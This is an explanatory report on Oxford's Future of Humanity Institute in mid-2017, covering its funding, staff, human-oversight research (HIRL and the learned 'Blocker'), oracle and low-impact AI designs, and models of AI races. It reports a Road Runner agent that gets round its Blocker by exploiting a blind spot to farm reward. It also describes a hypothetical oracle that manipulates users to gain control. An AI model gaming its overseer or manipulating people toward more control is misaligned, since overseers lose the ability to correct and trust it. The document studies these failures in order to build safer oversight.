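# The Future of Humanity Institute, July to September 2017

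## What was the Future of Humanity Institute in the summer of 2017?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects, especially the dangers that could end them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, initially for three years, with money from the futurist and philanthropist James Martin. It was part of both the Oxford Martin School and the Faculty of Philosophy, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Anders Sandberg (2024) blames its closure on faculty bureaucracy in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history that he does not claim is unbiased. The faculty froze fundraising and hiring from 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

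The unifying idea at FHI was existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's potential. The definition includes futures in which people survive, such as after a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Bostrom set out the concept in a 2002 paper, and FHI spent years on the problem of how to estimate such risks. Past frequencies are a poor guide to extinction, because anyone who looks back will find a history in which their own species survived. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark published a way to correct for this in 2005. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg described another problem in 2010. If a calculation puts the odds of a disaster at one in a billion, the chance of a mistake in the theory or the arithmetic is probably much larger, so the figure is less reassuring than it seems. They applied the point to earlier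 safety analyses of particle accelerators and found them somewhat flawed.

AI was one of several dangers FHI studied until 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about machines that surpass human intelligence. Sandberg says a large rise in FHI's funding began with the book's success.

By 2017 FHI had sorted its research into four areas, two of them about AI. The definitions below follow its *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017). The examples come from its report on July to September (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017), hereafter the Q3 update.

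- AI safety was computer science research on techniques for building safer AI systems. The quarter's example is "Trial without Error", a paper on having an overseer block an AI agent's dangerous actions while the agent learns.
- AI strategy was the study of how geopolitics, governance structures and strategic trends would affect the development of advanced AI. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist on leave from Yale, was writing a research agenda for the subject.
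- Biorisk was work with institutions around the world to reduce the risk from especially dangerous pathogens. FHI researchers published three papers in the journal *Health Security*.
- Macrostrategy was FHI's name for research into which considerations matter most for humanity's long-run future. Ord, a philosopher, was spending most of his time on a book about existential risk.

People moved freely between these areas. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, an author of the *Health Security* papers, was also modelling the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why such a large universe shows no sign of other civilisations. Eric Drexler lectured on atomically precise manufacturing and wrote documents meant to reframe the debate on AI safety.

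### The Q3 update as a source

The short Q3 update begins with a farewell to two departing staff members, then lists four "key outputs": a speech by Finland's president at the United Nations, the *Health Security* papers, "Trial without Error", and a podcast with Ord. The rest is seventeen entries, one for each researcher, most of them a few sentences long.

The update has no publication date, but it probably came out in October or the first days of November. The Future of Humanity Institute's news listing, which runs from newest to oldest, shows it as "Quarterly Update Autumn 2017", directly beneath an advertisement for a postdoctoral researcher in AI safety. *FLI October, 2017 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2017), from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with similar risks, included that advertisement on 6 November.

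FHI wrote this update about itself, for supporters and possible recruits, and chose what to include. Readers can't learn from it which projects stalled or which journals rejected a paper. Some entries are too vague to check. For example, FHI wrote that Bostrom "is advising some key actors in the AI space" without naming them or saying what the advice was about. FHI also left out its expected spending and the date until which its money should last, though it had included both in its two earlier updates that year.

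Adding up the outputs across updates would also overstate the total. Miles Brundage, FHI's policy research fellow, co-wrote a survey of deep reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which neural networks learn by trial and error. FHI reported the survey's acceptance in the second quarter and its preprint in the third, then listed it again under research in its fourth-quarter update.

According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*, Ord, Sandberg and Drexler were finalising a paper called "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox". The institute described the paper as finished in its update for the first quarter of 2017 (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017), but Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* dates the final version to June 2018.

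Readers can check most of the papers and public events in the Q3 update against other records, but FHI's influence is harder to verify. FHI wrote that Finland's president spoke about biological risk "following FHI's advice", but the speech could have had the same wording even if the advice made no difference.

### Staff

In its first years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. During 2016 it grew by a third, to around 24 people, a figure from its annual review that includes support staff and research associates. One associate, Jan Leike, worked at DeepMind, Google's AI company.

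FHI kept growing in 2017. In its Q2 update, it reported securing 50% more office space, which it would share with a proposed Institute for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and FHI had recruited the philosophers William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves to set up the institute. FHI was also planning to make its research management more modular. That autumn it advertised two research posts in AI safety and internships in AI safety and AI policy.

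The first-quarter update has entries for eleven researchers, and the third-quarter update has entries for seventeen. This slightly overstates the growth, since the seventeen include an intern and a visiting doctoral student, and Carrick Flynn, who has an entry only in the later updates, had joined in 2016. But the institute was growing, and most of the new names belonged to the AI strategy team. Sandberg puts the peak at around 40 staff, just before the pandemic.

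Two people left FHI in the third quarter, both of whom it described as "core to FHI's operational success". Kyle Scott moved back to the United States to work at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an organisation in the same field. Niel Bowerman went to a pilot project to improve the US government's capacity to make decisions on AI policy. Bowerman had been the contact for donors in both earlier updates of the year, and had given evidence on the ethics of AI to a committee of the European Parliament. In the previous quarter, FHI had hired two people for administration and web work and lost its office administrator, Kathryn Mecrow, to the Centre for Effective Altruism, so it had a lot of turnover in operations staff while it was expanding.

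### Money

The American grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended FHI's biggest grant of 2017, £1,620,452 ($1,995,425 at the time) in general support. FHI was then taking in and spending about £1 million a year, and most of its income came from academic grants that arrived irregularly. It planned to put £1 million of the new money into reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, and to spend the rest on junior staff. With a year's costs in reserve, FHI could offer someone a job without waiting for the result of a grant application. Open Philanthropy later noted that this support had helped pay for part of the Governance of AI Program, which FHI launched at the end of the year.

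Two older grants were also among FHI's main sources of funding. According to *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016), the Future of Life Institute recommended $1,500,000 for an AI policy research centre led by Bostrom and run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy had supplied that money, so Open Philanthropy was funding FHI's work in two ways.

The European Research Council had awarded Bostrom €2 million, according to the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015), for a project that looked for something better than the precautionary principle, the rule that calls for caution until science has resolved an uncertainty. According to the project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's research database, the investigation needed to resolve the uncertainty can itself be the source of catastrophic risk. The entry's examples include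 gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities to study it. The principle also gives no guidance when people disagree about ethics, such as how much they owe to future generations.

In the Q2 update, FHI expected to spend about £1.3 million in 2017. It thought its funds and pledged income would last until early 2020 if it made three new hires and grew no further. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million in 2018, but according to Sandberg, much of it went unspent because the faculty would not let FHI hire.

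Open Philanthropy also published its doubts about FHI. These are more useful than its praise, because a funder explaining a grant has reason to be kind and FHI's staff read the page before it was published. Open Philanthropy thought a substantial fraction of FHI's most impactful work came from Bostrom. Other grants already covered his salary and research, so extra money might achieve much less per pound. It also thought that junior researchers had little senior guidance and that FHI had relatively limited experience of policy work. FHI's technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology was "somewhat limited", which could reduce its credibility or lead it to miss important points, though Open Philanthropy expected recent and forthcoming hires to help with the technical gap. FHI was making plans to guide junior staff by the third quarter. Owen Cotton-Barratt was working on researcher training,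 and he led the two-year Research Scholars Programme that FHI opened in 2018.

A second outside opinion dates from December 2017, when an independent reviewer compared the year's output of several AI safety organisations with their budgets, for donors. FHI had asked to be left out. The reviewer complied and gave no view on whether to donate to FHI, but called the request disappointing because FHI seemed to have produced an impressive list of publications, many of them collaborations. The reviewer wrote that FHI would have been "a strong candidate" for donations, depending on its finances. This favourable opinion rested on limited evidence, since the reviewer looked almost entirely at papers, ignoring advice to governments and other outreach, and discussed only a couple of FHI's. The reviewer also had friends at FHI and had once applied for a job there. FHI's reasons for opting out are unknown,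 though it had funds until 2020 and so had little need of small donors.

### Macrostrategy

Ord had three books under way in the third quarter. He and Sandberg were still working on "Grand Futures". He had a complete manuscript, written with MacAskill and the philosopher Krister Bykvist, of what became *Moral Uncertainty*, about how people should act when they are unsure which ethical theory is correct. He spent most of his time on the third book, about existential risk, which became *The Precipice*. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's archived site, *Moral Uncertainty* and *The Precipice* were both published in 2020. Sandberg calls *The Precipice* the first book-length treatment of existential risk for a wide audience and credits it with influencing policy in Britain and at the United Nations.

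A paper by Ord and Greaves, "Moral Uncertainty about Population Ethics", was accepted for publication in the same months. Population ethics asks how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people, and much of FHI's case for its priorities depends on the answer. If the lives of people not yet born count in full, extinction is a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it also prevents every later generation. On some other views, people who never come to exist have lost nothing, and the case for prioritising the prevention of extinction must rest on the harm to the living. Ord argued for the importance of the long-term future in an interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice.

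Stuart Armstrong's technical report on anthropic decision theory addresses how to act when you may know everything about the world except your own place in it, such as which of several identical copies you are.

In September and October 2017, Sandberg chaired a programme on existential risk in Sweden, at the Gothenburg Centre for Advanced Studies, which belongs to the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology. In its Q3 update, FHI listed the subjects of seven strands of work from the programme, including near-misses with nuclear weapons, the smallest population from which humanity could recover, and information hazards (the harm that true information can do once it spreads). Another was the game theory of vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space changes state and destroys whatever the change reaches. FHI described the papers as "prepared", which in its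 updates could mean anything from a draft to a text ready for a journal.

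## What did FHI's technical work on AI safety find?

In *Trial without Error*, FHI's main technical paper of the quarter, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a human overseer could stop an AI agent from doing serious harm while it learned. Their method, Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL), prevented every catastrophe in two video games but only reduced them in a third. They also calculated that it would take far too much human time in more complex settings. William Saunders, Girish Sastry and Owain Evans worked at Oxford, and their co-author Andreas Stuhlmüller at Stanford.

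### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent through the results of its own actions. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. Training improves the agent's policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, so that the agent collects more reward over time. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arulkumaran, Deisenroth and colleagues, 2017), which Miles Brundage co-wrote, explains that the agent starts with no model of how its environment will respond and has to learn this by trial and error.

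Saunders and colleagues studied model-free agents, which, unlike some other agents, don't build a model as they go to predict what an action will do. A model-free agent learns to avoid an action only after taking it, or a similar one, and receiving a bad reward. This does no harm in a video game, but a car that learned this way would be unusable because it would have to hit pedestrians before it learned to avoid them.

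The authors considered two ways around the problem and found neither sufficient. An agent could make its mistakes in a simulation, but nobody can simulate people accurately enough for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. An agent could also start by imitating a human, but any deviation from the human's behaviour might be dangerous, and further RL could bring dangerous behaviour back. The remaining option was the safeguard already used in self-driving cars, a person ready to take control. Evans (2017) reported in a talk, *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, that in 2016 Google's cars drove 5,128 miles per intervention and Mercedes's drove two.

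### How HIRL works

In HIRL, a catastrophe is any action that the overseer considers unacceptable under all circumstances, even at the start of training. Driving too slowly, for example, is a poor choice but not a catastrophe. The overseer's decisions determine which actions count as catastrophes, so nobody has to write a formal definition.

1. The agent observes a state *s* and proposes an action *a*. A human sees both before anything happens.
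2. If the action is acceptable, the human lets it through. If it is catastrophic, the human sends a safe action *a\** to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty *r\** in place of the usual reward.
3. The software stores each pair of state and action with a label that records whether the human blocked it.
4. The researchers pause the game and train a classifier, the Blocker, to predict those labels.
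5. The Blocker replaces the human and oversees the agent from then on.

The Blocker scores each proposed action and blocks those above a threshold. Letting one catastrophe through is much worse than blocking a harmless move, so the researchers chose a threshold intended to catch every catastrophe and accepted some false alarms. They could start with a very low threshold and raise it until the agent had enough freedom to learn the game.

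The Blocker stays in place permanently, so it can still block a dangerous action if the agent explores at random or forgets what it has learned. HIRL also works with any RL algorithm, because it only intercepts what passes between the agent and the environment. HIRL's weakness is that the Blocker learns from the agent's early play but must also judge situations the agent reaches only after it improves.

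### Three Atari games

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the authors invented some:

- In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on Level 1, which usually happens when the Coyote touches it.

An overseer can prevent all of these at the last moment, so the choice favoured HIRL. The overseer also needed no skill at the games. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, since the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. Evans gave the example of a truck speeding on a slippery road, which is hard to stop in time, though an overseer can allow for this by stepping in early.

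Saunders and Sastry oversaw the agents themselves for about four hours, with the game slowed down. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With HIRL there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one in every 200 frames to one in every 10,000.

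The Pong Blocker also stopped all catastrophes when used on agents it had never seen, including one that had earlier earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. This is good evidence that it had learned the rule, although the rule was extremely simple.

### Why penalties were not enough

To test whether a large penalty could replace blocking, the authors trained agents that received penalties for catastrophes but were not blocked after the human finished overseeing. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could gain from the rest of the game. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but the rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the three games.

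The authors blamed catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network forgets something it had learned as it trains on newer experience. Once an agent avoids the forbidden zone, its new experience contains no examples of the penalty. As the network keeps training, it forgets the penalty, and eventually the agent enters the zone and has to learn it again.

They tested this explanation in Pong by counting how often an agent under HIRL attempted a catastrophe after it had learned the game. The Blocker stopped these attempts, which would otherwise have succeeded. The researchers varied whether the network was still learning and whether the agent picked its actions partly at random or always took the one its policy rated most probable.

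| Choice of action | Network still learning? | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Partly random | Yes | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable | Yes | 0.079 |
| Partly random | No | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable | No | 0 |

Removing random choices while the network was still learning raised the rate of attempted catastrophic actions, which suggests that random choices were not the main cause. Attempts became rarer only when learning stopped. In an agent that had already mastered Pong, the probability of a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3.

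This explanation is well supported for Pong, but the authors did not run the same test on the other games. There is another possible cause in Space Invaders, where the algorithm reduced every reward to plus or minus one, so the penalty could not outweigh what the agent gained by playing on.

### The Road Runner failure

Reinforcement learning agents often discover an exploit in Road Runner. They die at exactly the right time to repeat part of Level 1, where they score more than on the unfamiliar Level 2. A Blocker that prevented every death on Level 1 would remove the exploit.

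With the first version, deaths stayed rare for most of the training, but after 16 million frames they rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably failed to recognise the danger because that position looks different from the rest of the game. The agent eventually found this behaviour through random exploration, without planning to deceive the Blocker, and the extra points reinforced it.

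The authors then checked the 20,000 frames of training data and spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels. The retrained Blocker cut the death rate twentyfold, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. But they knew to correct the labels only because the agent had died many times, and in a real task the first death would already have broken the rule.

### The cost of human time

The authors estimated the human time that HIRL needs with a short formula:

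C = t × ρ × N

Here C is the total time a person spends overseeing, and t is the time needed to judge one observation. N is the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker, and ρ is the number of observations the person has to watch per catastrophe.

In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The time is this short because a new agent makes mistakes often. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting 120 examples from an agent that started out this careful would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 111 days. A safer agent takes longer to supervise because the human spends nearly all the time waiting for a mistake.

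Catastrophes that are hard to reach have the same effect. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, an agent can die by walking off a ledge. The authors thought that algorithms of the time might need 100 million frames to find all the rooms with ledges, and they estimated the human time at a year or more. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame, 100 million frames would take two and a half years without a break. They concluded that their version of HIRL would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to richer environments such as Minecraft.

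They proposed several remedies, most of which reduce one of the terms in the formula:

- A Blocker that learns from fewer examples would lower N. Overseers could help by explaining what made an action dangerous, though that also takes time.
- An agent that seeks out catastrophes early would lower ρ, and it could do some of this in a simulation.
- The human could take breaks while the agent is in familiar or safe territory. Whatever decides when to call the human back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.
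- A model-based agent might predict a catastrophe without causing one, as chemists avoid some substances that nobody has ever been exposed to.

Agents that learn faster find the dangers sooner, but they also learn to avoid them sooner, which leaves few examples for training the Blocker.

The published version, *Trial without Error* (2018), is more optimistic than the longer 2017 paper and a worse guide to what HIRL can do. In this three-page abstract for a conference in Stockholm, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues left out Road Runner and ended with optimism about more complex environments. They also wrote that supervising all of the Space Invaders training would have taken 125 hours, but their stated labelling rate of 40,000 frames in four hours implies 500 hours for the 5 million frames involved.

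In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders still saw the handover to the Blocker as a weak point. If an agent meets some situations only late in training, a person must either watch throughout or return whenever something new appears. Saunders thought it would be better to train the Blocker in advance, or to have the AI recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for feedback only then. Saunders also thought that people can often check whether an action is safe more easily than they can specify the best action, and expected that this idea might last.

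### Learning from interventions since 2017

According to *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020), HIRL formalized learning from human interventions but could not scale by itself. The most direct successor is *Look Before You Leap* (2021), which kept the Blocker and added a learned model of the environment. The agent uses the model to simulate several steps ahead, and the Blocker checks the simulated path before the agent acts. The method also uses a group of Blockers instead of one, to measure uncertainty. Recent robotics papers still cite HIRL, but their methods mostly derive from other algorithms.

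Training now takes much less human time, at least for short tasks. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot in the real world. Training took under 15 minutes per task, including about 7 minutes of supervision. A person with a joystick took over when necessary, and the robot learned to copy the person and to avoid the actions that had prompted the takeover. In a corridor, the delivery robot succeeded in 85% of trials with fixed obstacles and 90% with a moving person. Collisions and getting stuck counted as failures. These are good results for so little training, but HIRL's goal was zero catastrophes, and this method leaves no Blocker in place after training to catch mistakes.

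Supervising robot arms is still tiring and expensive, and Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call it a "human bottleneck". *UniIntervene* (2026) automates corrections and reports 57% fewer human interventions than earlier methods. In its successor, *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained an arm on five tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, in 29 to 131 minutes each. People controlled 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54.03% under a leading method that relies on an operator. The average success rate was 89.67%.

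Much of this saving came from knowledge built into the system. Automated helpers controlled over half of the training steps, either steering the arm towards a demonstrated path or following a plan for the task. When Lin and colleagues removed the planning helper, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. People remained responsible for safety and took over mainly early in training, when the robot was most likely to act dangerously.

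HIRL also required an environment slow enough for a person to intervene before harm occurred. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most methods for real robots still correct errors after they begin. In its experiments, operators wore a headset that showed the robot's planned motion for the next 1.5 seconds, and they could take over before it went wrong. Compared with a standard intervention method, average success rose from 44.0% to 70.3% with one type of policy and from 57.8% to 76.9% with another. The preview may not explain the whole improvement, since the team also changed how the robot learned from the corrections.

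The overseer's judgement is another limit. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with operating robots supervised three simulated tasks. They tended to intervene when the robot stalled, and their corrections were better than the robot's own action in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases. This is less of a concern for HIRL, because its overseers mainly have to recognise danger, not find the best move. But a Blocker copies its overseer's errors, as happened with the wrong labels in Road Runner.

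Selective querying has also advanced. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to call its supervisor when it predicted from past experience that help would be useful, and it raised fewer unnecessary alerts. They aimed for efficient teamwork, whereas Saunders and colleagues needed a system that never overlooks a new kind of catastrophe. A policy that learns from the average benefit of help can't guarantee that.

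### Other technical work

Evans was also working with Clare Lyle and Sebastian Schulze on active reinforcement learning, in which the agent must accept a penalty each time it observes its reward. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) had introduced the problem at a workshop in 2016. The project's results came out in March 2018 in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018). The paper compares the problem to a medical trial in which doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each extra patient, so at some point another result isn't worth the money.

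Standard learning methods handle this badly. The problem always penalizes an agent for asking about an action, so a simple agent learns never to ask and stops learning. Schulze and Evans had their agent simulate possible futures to estimate how useful the information would be later. This method was close to optimal on small problems and beat simpler agents on larger ones, but they found obstacles to scaling it up.

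Stuart Armstrong worked on more speculative designs for very powerful AI. One was the oracle, an AI that can only answer questions but might still choose its answers to manipulate people into giving it more control. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a "counterfactual" oracle that is rewarded only on the rare occasions when nobody sees its answer and an automatic system checks it against events, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. However, it predicts what would happen if nobody read the prediction, which may be wrong once people do. The paper's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that its users already consider safe. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) later adapted the counterfactual design so that the hidden answers occur only in the AI's planning.

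In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, a paper dated 2015, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) suggested the goal U = u − μR for an AI that acts in the world. Here u measures success at the task, R measures how much the AI changes the world, and μ sets how heavily that change counts. They would measure R by comparing the world with the AI switched on to one in which it was never switched on, perhaps across billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka.

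Low impact is hard to define because every action changes something. A useful measure has to ignore trivial changes, detect important ones and still let the AI do its job. Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed the field six years later in *Low-impact agency* and still called a formal definition elusive.

In their survey of deep RL, Arulkumaran and colleagues explained the main families of algorithms and the successes behind the field's growth, such as agents that learned Atari games directly from the screen. They also discussed how much data the algorithms needed. Running millions of trials on a physical robot would take too long and wear out the hardware. Learning a model of the environment could reduce the number of trials, but deep networks typically needed many samples to learn the model.

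## How did Allan Dafoe's AI governance group grow, and what did it study?

Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn founded the Global Politics of AI Research Group in 2016, and by the summer of 2017 they were organising FHI's AI strategy team. Its members studied how companies and countries might race to build advanced AI and how they might cooperate instead. Much of the work that was unfinished that summer came out in 2018. The group later became an independent think tank, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

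### From Yale to Oxford

Dafoe was an assistant professor of political science at Yale who studied the causes of war between great powers. He had long been interested in AI but planned to work on it only after getting tenure. In a podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he recalled telling friends not to worry yet, because machines were still worse than people at the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Dafoe decided that he couldn't wait, and contacted Nick Bostrom.

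Flynn was research project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). According to FHI's review of 2016, the group had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers by the end of its first year. FHI also planned to recruit an unnamed international relations specialist from a top American university, a description that fits Dafoe.

Dafoe used his year's leave from Yale to work with the group at FHI. In the third quarter of 2017 he was developing the group's relationship with the University of Oxford, and he and Miles Brundage wrote FHI's submission to a House of Lords committee.

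Several team members were students or visitors. The table follows the Future of Humanity Institute's Q3 update, with positions added from its other publications.

| Person | Position | Work in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Yale professor on leave, FHI research associate | Research agenda, openness, global cooperation |
| Carrick Flynn | FHI staff | Organising the team, surveillance, research coordination between countries |
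| Miles Brundage | FHI policy research fellow | Report on the misuse of AI |
| Ben Garfinkel | Researcher, in the group since its start at Yale | Case studies, international governance, the politics of blockchain |
| Jade Leung | New doctoral student at Oxford | International governance of long-term AI |
| Tamay Besiroglu | New intern | Game theory of AI races and ways to make them safer |
| Baobao Zhang | Yale doctoral student visiting Nuffield College, Oxford | Surveys of public opinion on AI |

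Much of this was early work. Leung, for example, was still reading about how governments had handled other emerging technologies. Flynn called this stage "disentangling", which meant working out what the problems were so that other researchers could start on them. Dafoe thought disentangling was the highest priority but hard to do with many people. Flynn also wrote an essay on careers in AI policy and strategy, which MIRI, an AI safety research institute in California, shared in its newsletter that autumn.

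### Why study races?

Dafoe explained his reasoning in a 2017 talk in Boston at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. He began by arguing that small wars are the most common, but the two world wars killed far more people, so someone who wants to reduce the harm from war should study the largest wars even if another one is unlikely. He then applied the same argument to extinction. If a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for a billion years, there would be about 10,000 trillion future lives, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would be valuable. He warned the audience not to take the numbers too seriously.

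The link between racing and safety was based on a conjecture that developers might be able to make a very capable AI system safe if they had enough time to test it before using it, and might find this almost impossible if they didn't. Safety would then depend on whether they had the time and the incentive to test, and a race would reduce both. Dafoe quoted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners on safety. Hassabis expected the problem to be especially hard with national governments.

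The conjecture may be wrong. Dafoe's December 2017 slides, *Governing the AI Revolution*, listed it among several views of how hard safety is. At one extreme, engineers would solve safety in the normal course of building a working system. At the other, safety was nearly impossible, like landing on the Moon without a test launch. In between, it might add 10% to 1,000% to the cost of development. Racing matters most in the middle of this range, because even hurried developers will manage safety if it is easy, and a few more years may not help if it is nearly impossible.

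Dafoe did not propose stopping AI development. He thought a halt was politically infeasible and would sacrifice large benefits, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

He also expected economic rivalry between countries. By his count, five or six of the world's ten most valuable companies were AI companies. Countries without one, such as France and Saudi Arabia, might try to create a national champion, as China was already doing. Dafoe called this "AI nationalism".

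Studying AI races could encourage them, because a country that believes its rivals are racing has a reason to race too. Dafoe gave the example of Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. News media and national security experts seized on it, but Putin had said it off the cuff while talking to students about their science projects, and had added that Russia would share its AI. Dafoe, who had himself used the phrase "AI arms races" in Boston, concluded that even talking about an arms race could make one more likely.

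### A model of an AI race

FHI had already published a mathematical model of the problem. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than taking risks.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
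- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Enmity, *e*, measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

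In an example with two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and both start at complete safety. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ, or 0.005. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now has an extra 0.01 chance of causing a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. These effects cancel out, so neither team has a reason to reduce its safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

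If each team knows its own capability, a weak team takes more risks to compensate, and in this example each team's best choice is *s* = *c*/2. The overall risk of disaster rises to 33%.

If everyone knows everyone's capability and enmity is 1, the runner-up would accept almost any risk to win. The leader is therefore secure only if it would stay ahead of a rival that took no precautions, so its safety can't exceed its lead. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses *s* = 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 42%.

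The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, lower enmity always reduces the risk, and extra teams usually increase it. Surprisingly, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for every team to know all the capabilities than to know only its own.

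These percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that all teams are equally hostile, that each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount, and that the first AI determines the outcome. In their model, teams go straight to the equilibrium instead of reacting to each other over time, and they can't make agreements.

The ban on agreements matters most for the finding about information, because countries would probably need to check on each other's progress to trust an agreement, and secrecy prevents that. "Racing to the Precipice" acknowledged that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. It also described AI research in 2013 as close to the case where nobody knows any developer's capability, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That case becomes less realistic as developers learn what their methods can do.

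FHI did not say whether Besiroglu's work on races in 2017 used this model.

### Openness, cooperation and who leads

The effects of openness were similarly hard to judge, because sharing discoveries can build trust between competitors but can also show them how close the race is. Bostrom had finished a paper on the strategic effects of openness in April 2016, and by the end of that year Brundage was turning his game-theoretic model of openness into a computer simulation. Dafoe was analysing the same subject in the third quarter of 2017.

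In his slides, Dafoe listed possible historical case studies for the group's work on international cooperation, such as the particle physics laboratory CERN, the fusion project ITER and the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. He told Wiblin and Harris that the world had almost achieved strong global governance of a powerful technology in 1946, and he largely blamed Stalin and the Soviet Union for the failure.

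Dafoe thought AI would be harder to control than nuclear technology. Planners in the 1940s could identify the inherently dangerous steps in producing nuclear material and concentrate on those. A powerful AI system built for a harmless task can often do a dangerous one too. AI is also useful in every part of the economy, so countries have much more to lose by holding back.

In Boston, an audience member asked what an AI governance board might look like. Dafoe had no design to recommend but suggested some basic features: a written constitution based on the common good, enough transparency for outsiders to check that the organisation was following it, and a peaceful way to replace the leaders. The difficulty was getting powerful countries to join, since they could reject even an ideal plan. The UN General Assembly has legitimacy because every country gets a vote, but it isn't necessarily effective.

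Flynn was studying whether one power or several would lead in advanced AI. A single leader would have less reason to race, but there might be nobody to restrain it. Dafoe worried that AI could help rulers monitor their citizens, and that autonomous weapons could remove the traditional protection of soldiers refusing to fire on crowds. If several powers kept competing, each might have to give up more and more of what it valued to keep up.

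### What became of the unfinished work

The research agenda was not public in the third quarter of 2017. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, dated the first draft to July 2017 and version 1.0 to 27 August 2018. He divided the field into three parts:

- The technical landscape covers what AI can do, how fast it is improving and how hard it is to make safe.
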